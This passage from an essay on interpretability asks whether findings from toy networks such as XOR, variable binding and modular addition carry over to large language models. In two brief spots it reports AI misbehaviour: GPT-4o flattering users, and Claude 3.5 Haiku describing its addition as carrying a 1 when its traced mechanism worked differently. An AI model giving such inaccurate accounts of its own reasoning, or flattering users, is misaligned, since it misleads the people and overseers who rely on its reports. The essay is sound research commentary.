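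The all-or-nothing claim doesn't transfer well to interpretability, because a program can match a network on more inputs or fewer, and a partial match may be enough to predict some of the network's mistakes. The warning about forecasts transfers better. A researcher who moves from programs with two variables to programs with five has made measurable progress, but may be no closer to explaining how a language model writes an essay. But the warning applies equally to researchers who begin with large models, since matching a two-variable program to one small part of a language model's behaviour is also only a first step.

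The early history of neural networks contains a clearer case of a simple system misleading people. In 1969, Minsky and Papert published a mathematical analysis of the perceptron, an early neural network. They proved, among other things, that a perceptron with one layer can't tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even unless it has an absurdly large number of parts. With two inputs, this task is XOR, and the difficulty takes only a few lines to show. Suppose the network answers "true" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To compute XOR, it must satisfy four conditions:

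- If both inputs are 0, the answer is false, so 0 ≤ t.
- If only the first input is 1, the answer is true, so w₁ > t.
- If only the second input is 1, the answer is true, so w₂ > t.
- If both inputs are 1, the answer is false, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

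Adding one hidden neuron solves the problem. Let h be 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2h is then 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 in the other two cases, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer every time.

 

Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they also guessed that extending perceptrons to more layers would prove "sterile". According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI then assumed that neural networks were finished, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were still working on them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus blame this partly on a philosophical prejudice in favour of symbols. They quote David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who would later work on the counting study, as pointing out that the theorems don't apply to systems even a little more complex than those Minsky and Papert analysed.

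A defender of simple cases can fairly reply that the proofs did not cause the damage. Minsky and Papert had called the question of more layers an important research problem. The damage came from treating a guess about perceptrons with more layers as if it had been proved, and more work on one-layer perceptrons would not have exposed that mistake.

### Who will write the program?

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper brought the argument to interpretability in 2023. He divided the work into proposing a program that might explain a network and then testing it. He thought testing might not be very difficult, but proposing a program resembles program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description or examples of what it should do. Computer scientists have studied program synthesis for decades, and Casper noted that their methods fail to scale to large problems.

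On a toy task, the difficulty of finding the right program is easy to miss because a person can supply it. If each step of a program is one of ten operations, there are 1,000 three-step programs and 10 billion ten-step programs. A person can often guess a suitable three-step program, but guessing becomes hopeless as programs get longer. Casper concluded that researchers should not expect people's solutions to toy problems to help with real ones, and that they needed to automate the search for explanations.

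Casper identifies a real obstacle but underestimates what toy tasks can teach about both steps. A person asked to write a program for modular addition would add the numbers and take the remainder. Hardly anyone would have proposed the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found by examining the network. So even a simple task can require researchers to find an unexpected program. But doing this for one small network took skilled people a lot of work, which supports Casper's view that they can't explain large models by hand.

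Testing is also harder than he suggested, as later work on XOR networks and flexible alignment maps showed. Much of that evidence came from toy networks, and it matters for testing explanations of large ones.

Part of the argument is also out of date. Casper, citing work from 2020, said that language models had had limited success translating between programming languages. They have since become much better at writing code, so they may be able to propose many more candidate programs than a person could. That would make reliable tests even more important.

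### How good are the replies?

A commenter on Casper's post argued that solving toy problems has, in a huge number of scientific cases, led to theories that help with real problems. Casper agreed, but said that toy problems in interpretability are fundamentally more tractable than real ones. He added that work on them should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits.

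The commenter's examples from other sciences refute the claim that toy problems never help, but we can't tell from them whether counting or modular addition will. Dreyfus's point about physics is more useful here because it suggests looking for elements and laws that the simple and complex cases share.

The same commenter argued that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can have benefits that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but a little hand-wavy. It is a fair reason for a field to keep some people working on simple tasks. But it isn't a basis for deciding how long to stay with a particular task, since almost any other task might also have unpredictable benefits.

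Casper described a pair of interpretability challenges as completely toy and added that future ones should not be. A commenter defended toy problems, arguing that they need few resources and that more people can work on them. They also let researchers isolate one part of a difficulty and try out methods that are too immature to justify a large investment, and researchers can discard the methods that don't scale.

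This reply is better because it doesn't require the toy network to resemble a large model. But researchers can only discard methods that don't scale if they try them at scale. The commenter agreed that the field shouldn't rely exclusively on toy problems, so the defence supports testing methods briefly on toy problems and then on harder ones. Casper answered by repeating his view that toy problems, selective choices of models and tasks, and a lack of scalability had held the field back, which doesn't address the case for quick trials on toy problems.

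Neel Nanda, first author on the 2023 study of modular addition, said in an interview that people who come to the field from theoretical arguments about AI risk often enjoy building elegant hypotheses around toy models. Some write detailed research proposals without a step to check whether the same thing happens in the language models they care about, which Nanda called a crucial mistake. His criticism implies that researchers should plan a test on a real model from the start, when a negative result can still change what they do next. He is clearly not telling them to abandon toy tasks, since he has done some of the best-known work on one himself.

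One reader replied that toy models may have features that current language models lack but more advanced ones will acquire. This is possible, so failing a check against current models doesn't prove a toy result worthless. But if researchers could excuse every failure this way, no check would ever count against a toy model. Anyone who makes this argument should say which future models would show the feature, and why.

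### Problems that people already have

Christopher Potts is an interpretability researcher who helped develop causal abstraction. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, rather than demonstrating their methods only on toy problems and hoping that someone else will find a serious use for those methods.

Potts gives an example from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. By his account, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one found a circuit or used mechanistic analysis to give a warning. Potts says that he would have been convinced of interpretability's value for safety if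 it had played a meaningful part, but that he still had no such success story.

This doesn't show that toy tasks caused the failure. Researchers who had studied large models for years didn't provide the warning either. The example does show an advantage of practical problems, since they come with a test that the researcher didn't design. If someone claims to have found the mechanism behind a model's flattery, others can test the claim by using it to try to reduce the flattery. With a counting network, the researcher usually chooses the task, the candidate programs and the measure of success. A practical fix can still work for the wrong reason, so this test supplements interchange interventions without replacing them.

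Potts is more optimistic than Casper about interpretability's usefulness for engineering. He lists several cases in which studying networks led to better ones, including a 2013 method that its inventors used to find a leading image classifier, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved image-processing transformers. These cases counter the complaint that interpretability has produced nothing useful, but they are weaker evidence for the value of studying toy tasks, since the two described here involve networks that process real images.

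Potts also reminds sceptics that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption, and information theory irrelevant until digital communication. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a line of research outright, which is how he uses them. But they include only fields that eventually succeeded, so they give little reason to expect any particular line to succeed.

His recommendations leave plenty of room for simple tasks. He wants more deep theoretical work as well as rich analyses of phenomena that people care about, and he likes that careful theory and wild experiments go on side by side. He objects to choosing only toy problems. He is partly trying to win over sceptical colleagues and recruit more of them, which is a reason for the field as a whole to take on some harder problems, but not for every researcher to do so. Someone who studies counting could meet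 much of his concern by working with a colleague who has a larger model and a problem to solve.

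## What do richer programs reveal in small networks?

Some researchers study richer programs in small networks instead of large language models. They train a small network from scratch on a harder task, so they still choose every example it receives and can run thousands of interventions on it. If they find something new, the harder program is a more likely cause than training on web text.

### Following a chain of assignments

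Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to read short programs and report the value of one variable. Each program has 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or to an earlier letter, and a 17th line that asks for the value of one letter. Here is a shortened example:

```
1  a = 4
2  k = a
3  b = 8
4  q = b
5  m = b
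6  z = q
7  #z:
```

We work backwards from the question. Line 6 sets z to q, line 4 sets q to b, and line 3 sets b to 8, so the answer is 8, after three steps. The other lines are distractors. Lines 1 and 2 form a separate chain, and line 5 branches off the right chain at b. The real programs need between one and four steps. They are much richer than a counter with two variables, because they have up to 16 names to keep apart and the names that matter change every time.

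Easier versions of the task did not work. In early experiments with fewer distractors or shorter chains, networks found shortcuts, such as picking the answer that belonged to the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made long chains more likely to grow: a chain of three steps was 27 times as likely to gain another line as a chain of one. This produced programs with several long chains, and they balanced the programs across the four lengths. So a researcher who had stayed with the easy version would have studied a different mechanism, not a simpler form of the same one. (Strictly, the researchers changed the mix of inputs and left the rule alone.)

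The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million weights. It is far bigger than the two-layer counting transformers, so network size changed along with the program. The network trained on 450,000 programs and reached over 99.9% accuracy on programs it had not seen.

### A shortcut that stayed

For the first 800 training steps, accuracy was about 12%, barely better than picking one of ten digits at random. It then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000, when it began to climb again, eventually passing 99%. Six runs with different random starting weights went through the same three phases. In the counting networks, by contrast, accuracy and IIA had mostly risen together, with no sign of an earlier strategy.

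In the middle phase, the network mostly answered with the number on line 1. That line always contains a digit, since there is no earlier letter to refer to, and long chains tend to start early. The network got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1. It also had a weaker tendency to answer with a number from line 2, which brought accuracy to about 65% when the answer was there. In the example above, the line-1 shortcut gives the wrong answer, 4.

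To find out what replaced the shortcuts, Wu and colleagues ran interchange interventions with a source program that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. They swapped the residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. In our example, the source would have b = 3, and a swap that changed the answer from 8 to 3 would show that the number was carried at that token and layer.

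When the answer was further down the program, the number moved along the chain. In our example, the 8 would stay on line 3 for the first several layers. Around layers 6 and 7, attention would copy it to the b on line 4, and the next few layers would carry it to the q on line 6. It would reach the z in the question by about layer 10, and layer 11 would pass it to the final colon, where the network gives its answer.

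The researchers also swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the separate attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps of the chain. The network therefore seems to reuse some of its parts across steps, which one-step programs could not have revealed.

When the answer was on line 1, the number usually went straight to the final colon after the first layer, skipping the chain. This line-1 shortcut remained active through the end of training, with swaps at that point succeeding over 80% of the time, while the line-2 shortcut faded. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the shortcut and overrides it only when necessary.

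A simpler test, with no interventions, supports these findings. The network was given programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The shortcut gives the right answer on programs of the usual length, so testing accuracy on those programs doesn't reveal it.

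This is good evidence that the two mechanisms coexist, but it doesn't show whether the general one depends on the shortcut. Testing that would require disabling the shortcut and checking whether the rest still works. The finding needed a task on which a shortcut is right about half the time, though it may not have needed chains of four steps. A correct counter or adder doesn't obviously offer such a shortcut.

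### Gaps in the account

Wu and colleagues also looked for separate places where the network stores names and values. They picked the 10 directions in the activity that best predicted the digit and the 26 that best predicted the letter, then swapped only those. The swaps succeeded 92.17% of the time for digits and 87.08% for letters. This separation resembles ordinary computer memory, which keeps an address apart from its contents. One-step programs would probably have been enough to find it.

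The results for four-step programs fit less neatly. After the second line of the chain, swapping the activity at any one place no longer changes the answer, although the network still gets these programs right. One possible reason is redundancy, which single swaps can miss.

The network also did well on chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer was not on the first two lines. It can't be moving the number one step per layer, because it has only 12 layers. It could instead be using pointer doubling, in which every line first looks up the line it refers to, then looks up whatever that line has found, and so on. Each line's reach doubles each time, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so four doublings would cover 13 steps. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) mentions pointer doubling as something transformers can do when they run the same layers repeatedly,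 but nobody has shown that this network does it.

The 13-step result may also have a simpler explanation. If the test programs kept 16 assignment lines, a 13-step chain that starts on line 3 or later leaves only three other lines, at least two of them before the chain. The program then contains very few wrong numbers, and a crude rule such as "take the last digit in the program" would often work. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a general procedure than it first appears.

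Finally, the researchers tested whether the network keeps a full table of every letter's current value, as a Python interpreter would. They trained probes on the network's activity at the end of each line. The best probe recovered only 30.87% of the assigned values, and the whole table only 8.90% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the relevant variables. But it reads from left to right, so nothing it computes on the first 16 lines can depend on which letter is queried on the 17th. In our example, it has to give line 5 as much weight as line 4. The probes looked for all the values in one place, but the network more likely leaves each value on its own line and never gathers them.

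### Adding one piece at a time

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, come closest to making a program richer in measured steps. They trained one two-layer transformer on modular addition with a modulus of 59, using no variables, one variable or two:

- 17 + 32
- b = 17, then b + 32
- b = 17 and c = 32, then b + c

The answer is 49 each time. The network has two parts. Attention fetches the two numbers, either from the sum itself or from the lines that define the letters, and the last layer's neurons add them. When the researchers fed pairs of numbers directly to the adding part, it added 99.94% of all 3,481 pairs correctly. The activity reaching this part was almost the same whether the sum used letters or plain numbers. Its neurons also had the wave-like responses that earlier work on modular addition had found.

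This is some of the best evidence for starting with simple tasks, because someone who already understood modular addition would have recognised half of this network immediately.

The other half appeared only with variables. The network learned plain addition within about 5,000 training steps, and shortly afterwards it suddenly learned most sums with letters. But until about step 15,000, it kept failing when the letter b was in a position where it had never appeared during training. In a second run, the same problem occurred with k instead. By the end of training, accuracy on unfamiliar positions was 99.6%.

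Exoo and colleagues analysed the network's internals in only one run, though they expect other runs to match. Their training data always included plain sums, so the network could learn addition separately and reuse it. A network that saw only sums with two letters might not develop such a tidy part for addition.

In modular addition, the token for 5 always means 5, so a network can give it a fixed place on a circle. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) removed this regularity by training transformers on algebra problems in which the symbols have no fixed meaning. The networks learned to manipulate symbols instead of using the geometric methods familiar from fixed-meaning tasks. By contrast, networks still used the wave-like adding method when variables were added to the task. This difference would have been hard to predict from modular addition alone.

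### Checking every possibility

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, had studied a network that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each with two parts joined by "or", and the network has to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. For example, "p or q" and "not p or q" are both satisfied if q is true. If we add "p or not q" and "not p or not q", no choice satisfies all four.

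A two-layer transformer correctly classified 99.76% of formulas with ten conditions and up to five variables as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The first layer gathers each condition into a single position, much as a parser would. The second layer uses 34 neurons to test the formula against the 32 possible combinations of true and false for five variables. Each neuron responds to formulas that particular combinations satisfy, and one strong response is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable".

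Computer scientists know much faster methods for long formulas, but this network did not need them. With 20 variables there would be over a million combinations, too many for 34 neurons to check this way. So even this richer program was too small to show whether a network would learn a faster method.

Palumbo and colleagues used the network to try out four requirements, which they call axioms, for a valid interpretation. They divide both the network and the program into matching stages, then ask:

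1. If we run the program from the start, does its state after each stage match the network's?
2. If we give one stage of the program the network's actual state, does it produce the network's next state?
3. If the program replaces all the network's stages up to some point, does the final answer stay the same?
4. If the program replaces just one stage, does the final answer stay the same?

The first and third requirements catch errors that build up across stages. If each of ten stages is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 20%. The first two also compare internal states directly, whereas IIA measures only the output.

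That difference mattered. The researchers had two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists the combinations that make each neuron respond. The other uses decision trees, or branching series of yes-or-no questions, because some combinations make a neuron respond less. The figures are upper estimates of the error:

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas where the description gets at least one neuron wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
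| Formulas where the answer changes if the description replaces the network up to that point | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists preserved the network's answers better but were clearly worse at describing its interior, so a researcher who measured only the output would have kept the wrong description. Neither description is very exact. The replacements worked this well only when the researchers set each active neuron to a value above the threshold for counting it as active. Without that increase, the lists changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas and the trees changed it on 24.9%.

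Palumbo and colleagues then applied the same axioms to the modular addition network from 2023. The original explanation passed only under a generous rule for which internal states count as equal. When they instead rounded the values at the middle stage to one decimal place, the explanation failed on every input. Angles and cosines vary continuously, so researchers have to choose how close two values must be to count as equal. The conditions and truth values in the 2-SAT network are easier to compare, and in that respect the richer program gave the clearer test. But the axioms didn't depend on the richer program. The conflict between the two descriptions came from the 2-SAT network, though a smaller logic task might have produced one too.

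### Letting a computer write the program

In all these studies, people worked out what the network was doing, rather than automating the search as Stephen Casper had urged. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) took an early step toward automation with MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python code.

MIPS trains the smallest network it can find that solves a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. It sorts the network's hidden states into clusters, labels the clusters with whole numbers or bits, and searches for short formulas that connect them. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds column by column and carries the 1.

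MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The researchers had already discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on nearly half of the networks that had learned their tasks.

| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Adding binary numbers | Adding numbers in bases 3 to 7 |
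| Running total, modulo 3 | Running total, modulo 4 to 8 |
| Sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | Largest or smallest number so far |
| Whether the last 3 bits contain an odd number of ones | The same for the last 4 bits |
| Whether all the bits so far contain an odd number of ones | Most common number so far |
| Whether the last two numbers are equal | Balanced brackets, palindromes, division by 3, 5 or 7 |

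The number of variables doesn't explain the failures. MIPS succeeded at summing the last seven numbers but failed at adding two digits and a carry in every base above 2, even though the sum requires remembering more. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for failure. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of states, and no short formula fits a table with errors. In other cases, such as finding the most common number, the network stored a continuous quantity, and MIPS looks only for whole numbers and bits. Many of the failures were near misses, so they are poor evidence that the networks had no program to find.

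A correct program can also be hard to read. Without the simplifying step, the code for adding the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the code stored five numbers and added them up.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating small transformers into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror what a transformer does. The method then uses interventions to remove every line that makes little difference. For one network that finds the most common character in a string, the translation had 16,201,616 lines, of which three were enough. For a smaller network trained on the same task, the method reduced 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program. The task is close to one that MIPS failed to solve, but Huang and colleagues accept a program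 that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, while MIPS required 100%.

They trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. Some networks handled the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and the method found a short program for all eight. It found none for the three tasks where the networks failed on longer inputs. On a second set of tasks, which involved recognising patterns in strings, the method succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and for none of the 3 that didn't. A network's ability to handle longer inputs was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether it had a short program inside.

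The richness of a program was a poor guide to whether the method would work. In a group of tasks involving brackets nested to different depths, the method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at 3, during a preliminary step that simplifies the network. The shortest program came from depth 4 rather than depth 2. Seeing this pattern required comparing several tasks. A researcher who insisted on finishing each depth before trying the next would have stopped at 3 and missed the clearest result.

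Extracted code can also help explain a network's errors. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers whose restricted design lets researchers read their code directly. In one case, the program correctly counted seven occurrences of an item but gave a wrong answer because it had no output label for seven. From the accuracy score alone, the network would have seemed unable to count.

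## Do findings from simple tasks hold in large language models?

A pretrained language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, with the same weights that it uses for everything else. Nobody chose its training examples to suit an experiment, and predicting them may never have required a procedure that works for every sum. Addition is a good test of whether findings carry over because researchers have studied it closely in both small and large networks. However, the first success in a large model came from a different task, where a method carried over rather than a finding.

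### Two yes-or-no variables in seven billion parameters

In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say yes only if an item's price fell between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. It answered about 85% of these questions correctly when the two amounts were $2.50 to $7.50 apart.

They compared four programs, each of which would answer every question correctly:

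| Program | Variable tested | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the price range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | The two bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

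Swaps can distinguish these programs. Suppose the base question has a range of 1.30 to 8.55 and a price of 3.50, so the answer is yes. The source question has a range of 4.00 to 9.00 and a price of 2.00, which is below the lower bound. If we move the result of the lower-bound check from the source to the base, the first program changes its answer to no. The midpoint program instead checks whether the price is within half the range's width of the midpoint. If we move the source's midpoint of 6.50 into the base, the price is 3.00 away from it, which is less than half the width of the base range (3.625), so the answer is still yes.

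The two programs that check bounds fit much better. They don't conflict, because the lower-bound program leaves the other check inside its last step. Tests on new prices and prompts suggest that fitting the rotation didn't supply the skill, even though the IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy. A rotation fitted on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51, which was not used to fit it. Rotations also kept an IIA of 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A rotation fitted to a model with random weights reached 0.69 at best, barely more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero on the same tests.

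So the method worked in a network far larger than those it was first tried on, but the program was still as small as the one for hierarchical equality, with at most two intermediate variables. The program also leaves out what seems hardest for a network, which is working out whether 3.50 is more than 1.30. And because the program is always right, it can't explain the 15% of questions that Alpaca got wrong. The result shows that causal abstraction can work in a large network, but not whether it can work with a more complex program.

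### Circles again

Addition gives a more direct comparison with the small networks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three pretrained models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

When they looked at how GPT-J stores numbers, they found a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, and several circles. They combined these in one formula:

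helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix that places the nine resulting values in the network's activity. With one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a spring. A period of 10 means that a number returns to the same angle every ten steps, so that circle records the last digit. Adding 36 and 59 then means adding their angles:

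| | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 129.6° |
| 59 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 212.4° |
| Total, less any full turns | 180° | 0° | 180° | 342° |

These are the angles for 95, which is odd, is divisible by 5, ends in 5, and is 95 hundredths of the way round the largest circle. All four circles repeat after 100, so 95 and 195 have the same angles and differ only in their position on the line.

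To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on sums such as 71 + 59. They replaced the activity at 71 with what the helix formula gives for 36, and measured how much the network's score for 95, the answer to the intended sum 36 + 59, rose. At the best layer, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted activity recorded from the intended sum. The circles alone gave 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal relevance, so the formula can't fit just any data.

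The helix did less well on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, while a generic summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.65. The generic summary also did better on dividing by 5 and on solving x − a = 0. GPT-J therefore probably stores something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture, even if the model makes little use of it for addition.

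Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer.

The evidence for circles is strong, but the evidence for the Clock is weaker. The Clock and the Pizza differ in how they combine the two helices, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation, although they suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities. They cite work showing that neurons in a Pizza network also produce waves in the full sum, so a helix for 95 at the last position is compatible with either. The account is weakest for Llama3.1-8B, which adds best of the three models, because the helix for the sum had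 less causal effect there than in the other two.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and found a large collection of neurons that each follow a crude rule, and no single procedure.

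The running example is 226 − 68, which is 158. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns in the inputs, such as an even first number. No single neuron is enough to pick out 158, but many of them raise its score slightly, and together they give it a higher score than any other number.

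The researchers first found the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, which accounted for 96% of its performance on their measure. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough. They then compared each important neuron with a list of possible rules and counted a match when the inputs that activated the neuron most overlapped sufficiently with those the rule covers. They classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation this way.

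A label of this kind could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it by switching off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several relevant rules at once reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from irrelevant ones. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to roughly the problems that their rules cover.

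The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues thought the model might fail when too few rules applied, but on average more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right. The rules' total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on average when the model failed, but such a small difference doesn't let anyone predict which sums it will get wrong.

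They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that its rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism. The small transformer, by contrast, generalised suddenly after a long period of memorising. But the analysis of Pythia began at step 23,000, the earliest saved version they examined that was good at arithmetic, and continued at intervals of 10,000 steps, so it would have missed a sudden change before step 23,000.

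### Estimate the size, look up the last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They trained a more readable network to imitate the model's neuron layers. This network represents the layers' activity as features, many of which respond to a pattern that a person can name, and the researchers traced which features influenced others. The imitation is imperfect, with a reconstruction error of about 22% in the largest version, so they also checked their explanation by intervening on features in the original model.

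The model adds 36 and 59 along two main paths. One uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other works only on last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths determine the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and near 92 that number is 95.

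The second path looks like a memorised addition table for single digits, which many people also rely on. The rest differs from the method children learn at school, because nothing carries a 1 from the units to the tens. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. This explanation is no evidence about what the network did.

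This account overlaps with each of the others. The feature for sums near 92 resembles the neuron for answers between 150 and 180. The last-digit features repeat every ten numbers, like a circle of period 10. The Anthropic researchers saw their features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the helix method. But they also found some features that waves don't describe well, such as those for numbers that begin with 95.

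The helix and the heuristics therefore seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the models store numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues with what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that activates when a sum ends in 5 fits a heuristic, but it may also be responding to one angle on a circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a formula made of waves and straight lines, the model performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. Similarly, in the dispute over card shuffles, two groups found the same information in a network but disagreed about how the network used it. Most plausibly, circles are a large part of how these models store numbers, and many specialised neurons, rather than a single calculation, turn the stored numbers into answers.

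### What carried over from the small networks

The small and large models resemble each other most clearly in how they divide the work between attention and neurons. In the two-layer transformer that learned both plain sums and sums with letters, attention fetched the numbers and the neurons added them. In large language models, Nikankin and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads copy information to the last position, where neurons do most of the calculating, and so did Kantamneni and Tegmark. The circles also appeared in the large models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea for their account directly from the small network.

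The small network represented numbers on circles with spacings that suited a modulus of 113, while the pretrained models use periods that suit base 10. Pretrained models also represent a number's size along a line, which modular addition doesn't need. Most importantly, the account of pretrained models is less exact. Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's output scores with a short formula and slightly improved its performance, but nobody has done that with GPT-J.

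Network size doesn't explain all of these differences. Ordinary addition is a different task from modular addition, and a small network trained on it might not have used circles either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trains models on addition from scratch and varies how they split numbers into tokens. Suppose each token holds three digits, and the model has to add 1,234,567 and 2,345,678. The last three digits of each number sum to 1,245, but the last token of the answer holds only 245. To produce that token, the model must add modulo 1,000, and circles emerge. If the whole answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and how the model represents numbers depends on the training procedure and partly on chance.

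Modular addition is less artificial than it seemed, because it is part of ordinary addition in any model that splits long numbers this way. The studies of GPT-J and Llama used only answers that fit in one token, which limits how far we can generalise from them. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, which gives every digit its own token, must use additional steps to combine the digits.

However, large models don't necessarily solve modular tasks the way small networks do. Finding the month that comes six months after October is addition with a modulus of 12, so the results from small networks suggest that a large model would use a circle with twelve positions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama instead reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition. A model that already has a general method for adding may not need to develop a separate circle for each cycle, while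 a small network trained on only one modulus has no such method to reuse.

Other recent work connects these internal patterns to mistakes. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites findings by Štefánik and colleagues that how closely a model's representation of an answer follows the expected waves predicts the accuracy of its arithmetic. It also cites Wen and colleagues, who found that errors in adding very long numbers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such carry on two-digit sums, so longer sums may require a mechanism that short ones don't reveal. If the link between waves and accuracy holds up, it would be more useful than the discovery of the waves, because we could use it to tell when to distrust an answer.

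This evidence supports a modest transfer. Researchers got ideas from small networks about what to look for in large models, and they found some of it, but they didn't learn how much of a large model's behaviour it would explain. The pretrained models in which researchers have traced addition in most detail date from 2021 to 2024. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, so the strongest models of 2026 could add differently.

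### Holding a value for later

Running a program with variables requires keeping a value without immediately returning it as the answer. The transformer trained on 17-line programs did this by leaving each value on its own line until attention copied it along the chain. That network had learned only this task, whereas a pretrained model has to use the context to distinguish a final answer from a number it will need later.

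Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the expression (4 + 5) * 3 with 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 promoted 9 as the next token, but other features, which responded to the type of expression, steered the model towards using 9 as an intermediate step in the multiplication. The model can therefore use the same addition features for a plain sum or for part of a longer calculation.

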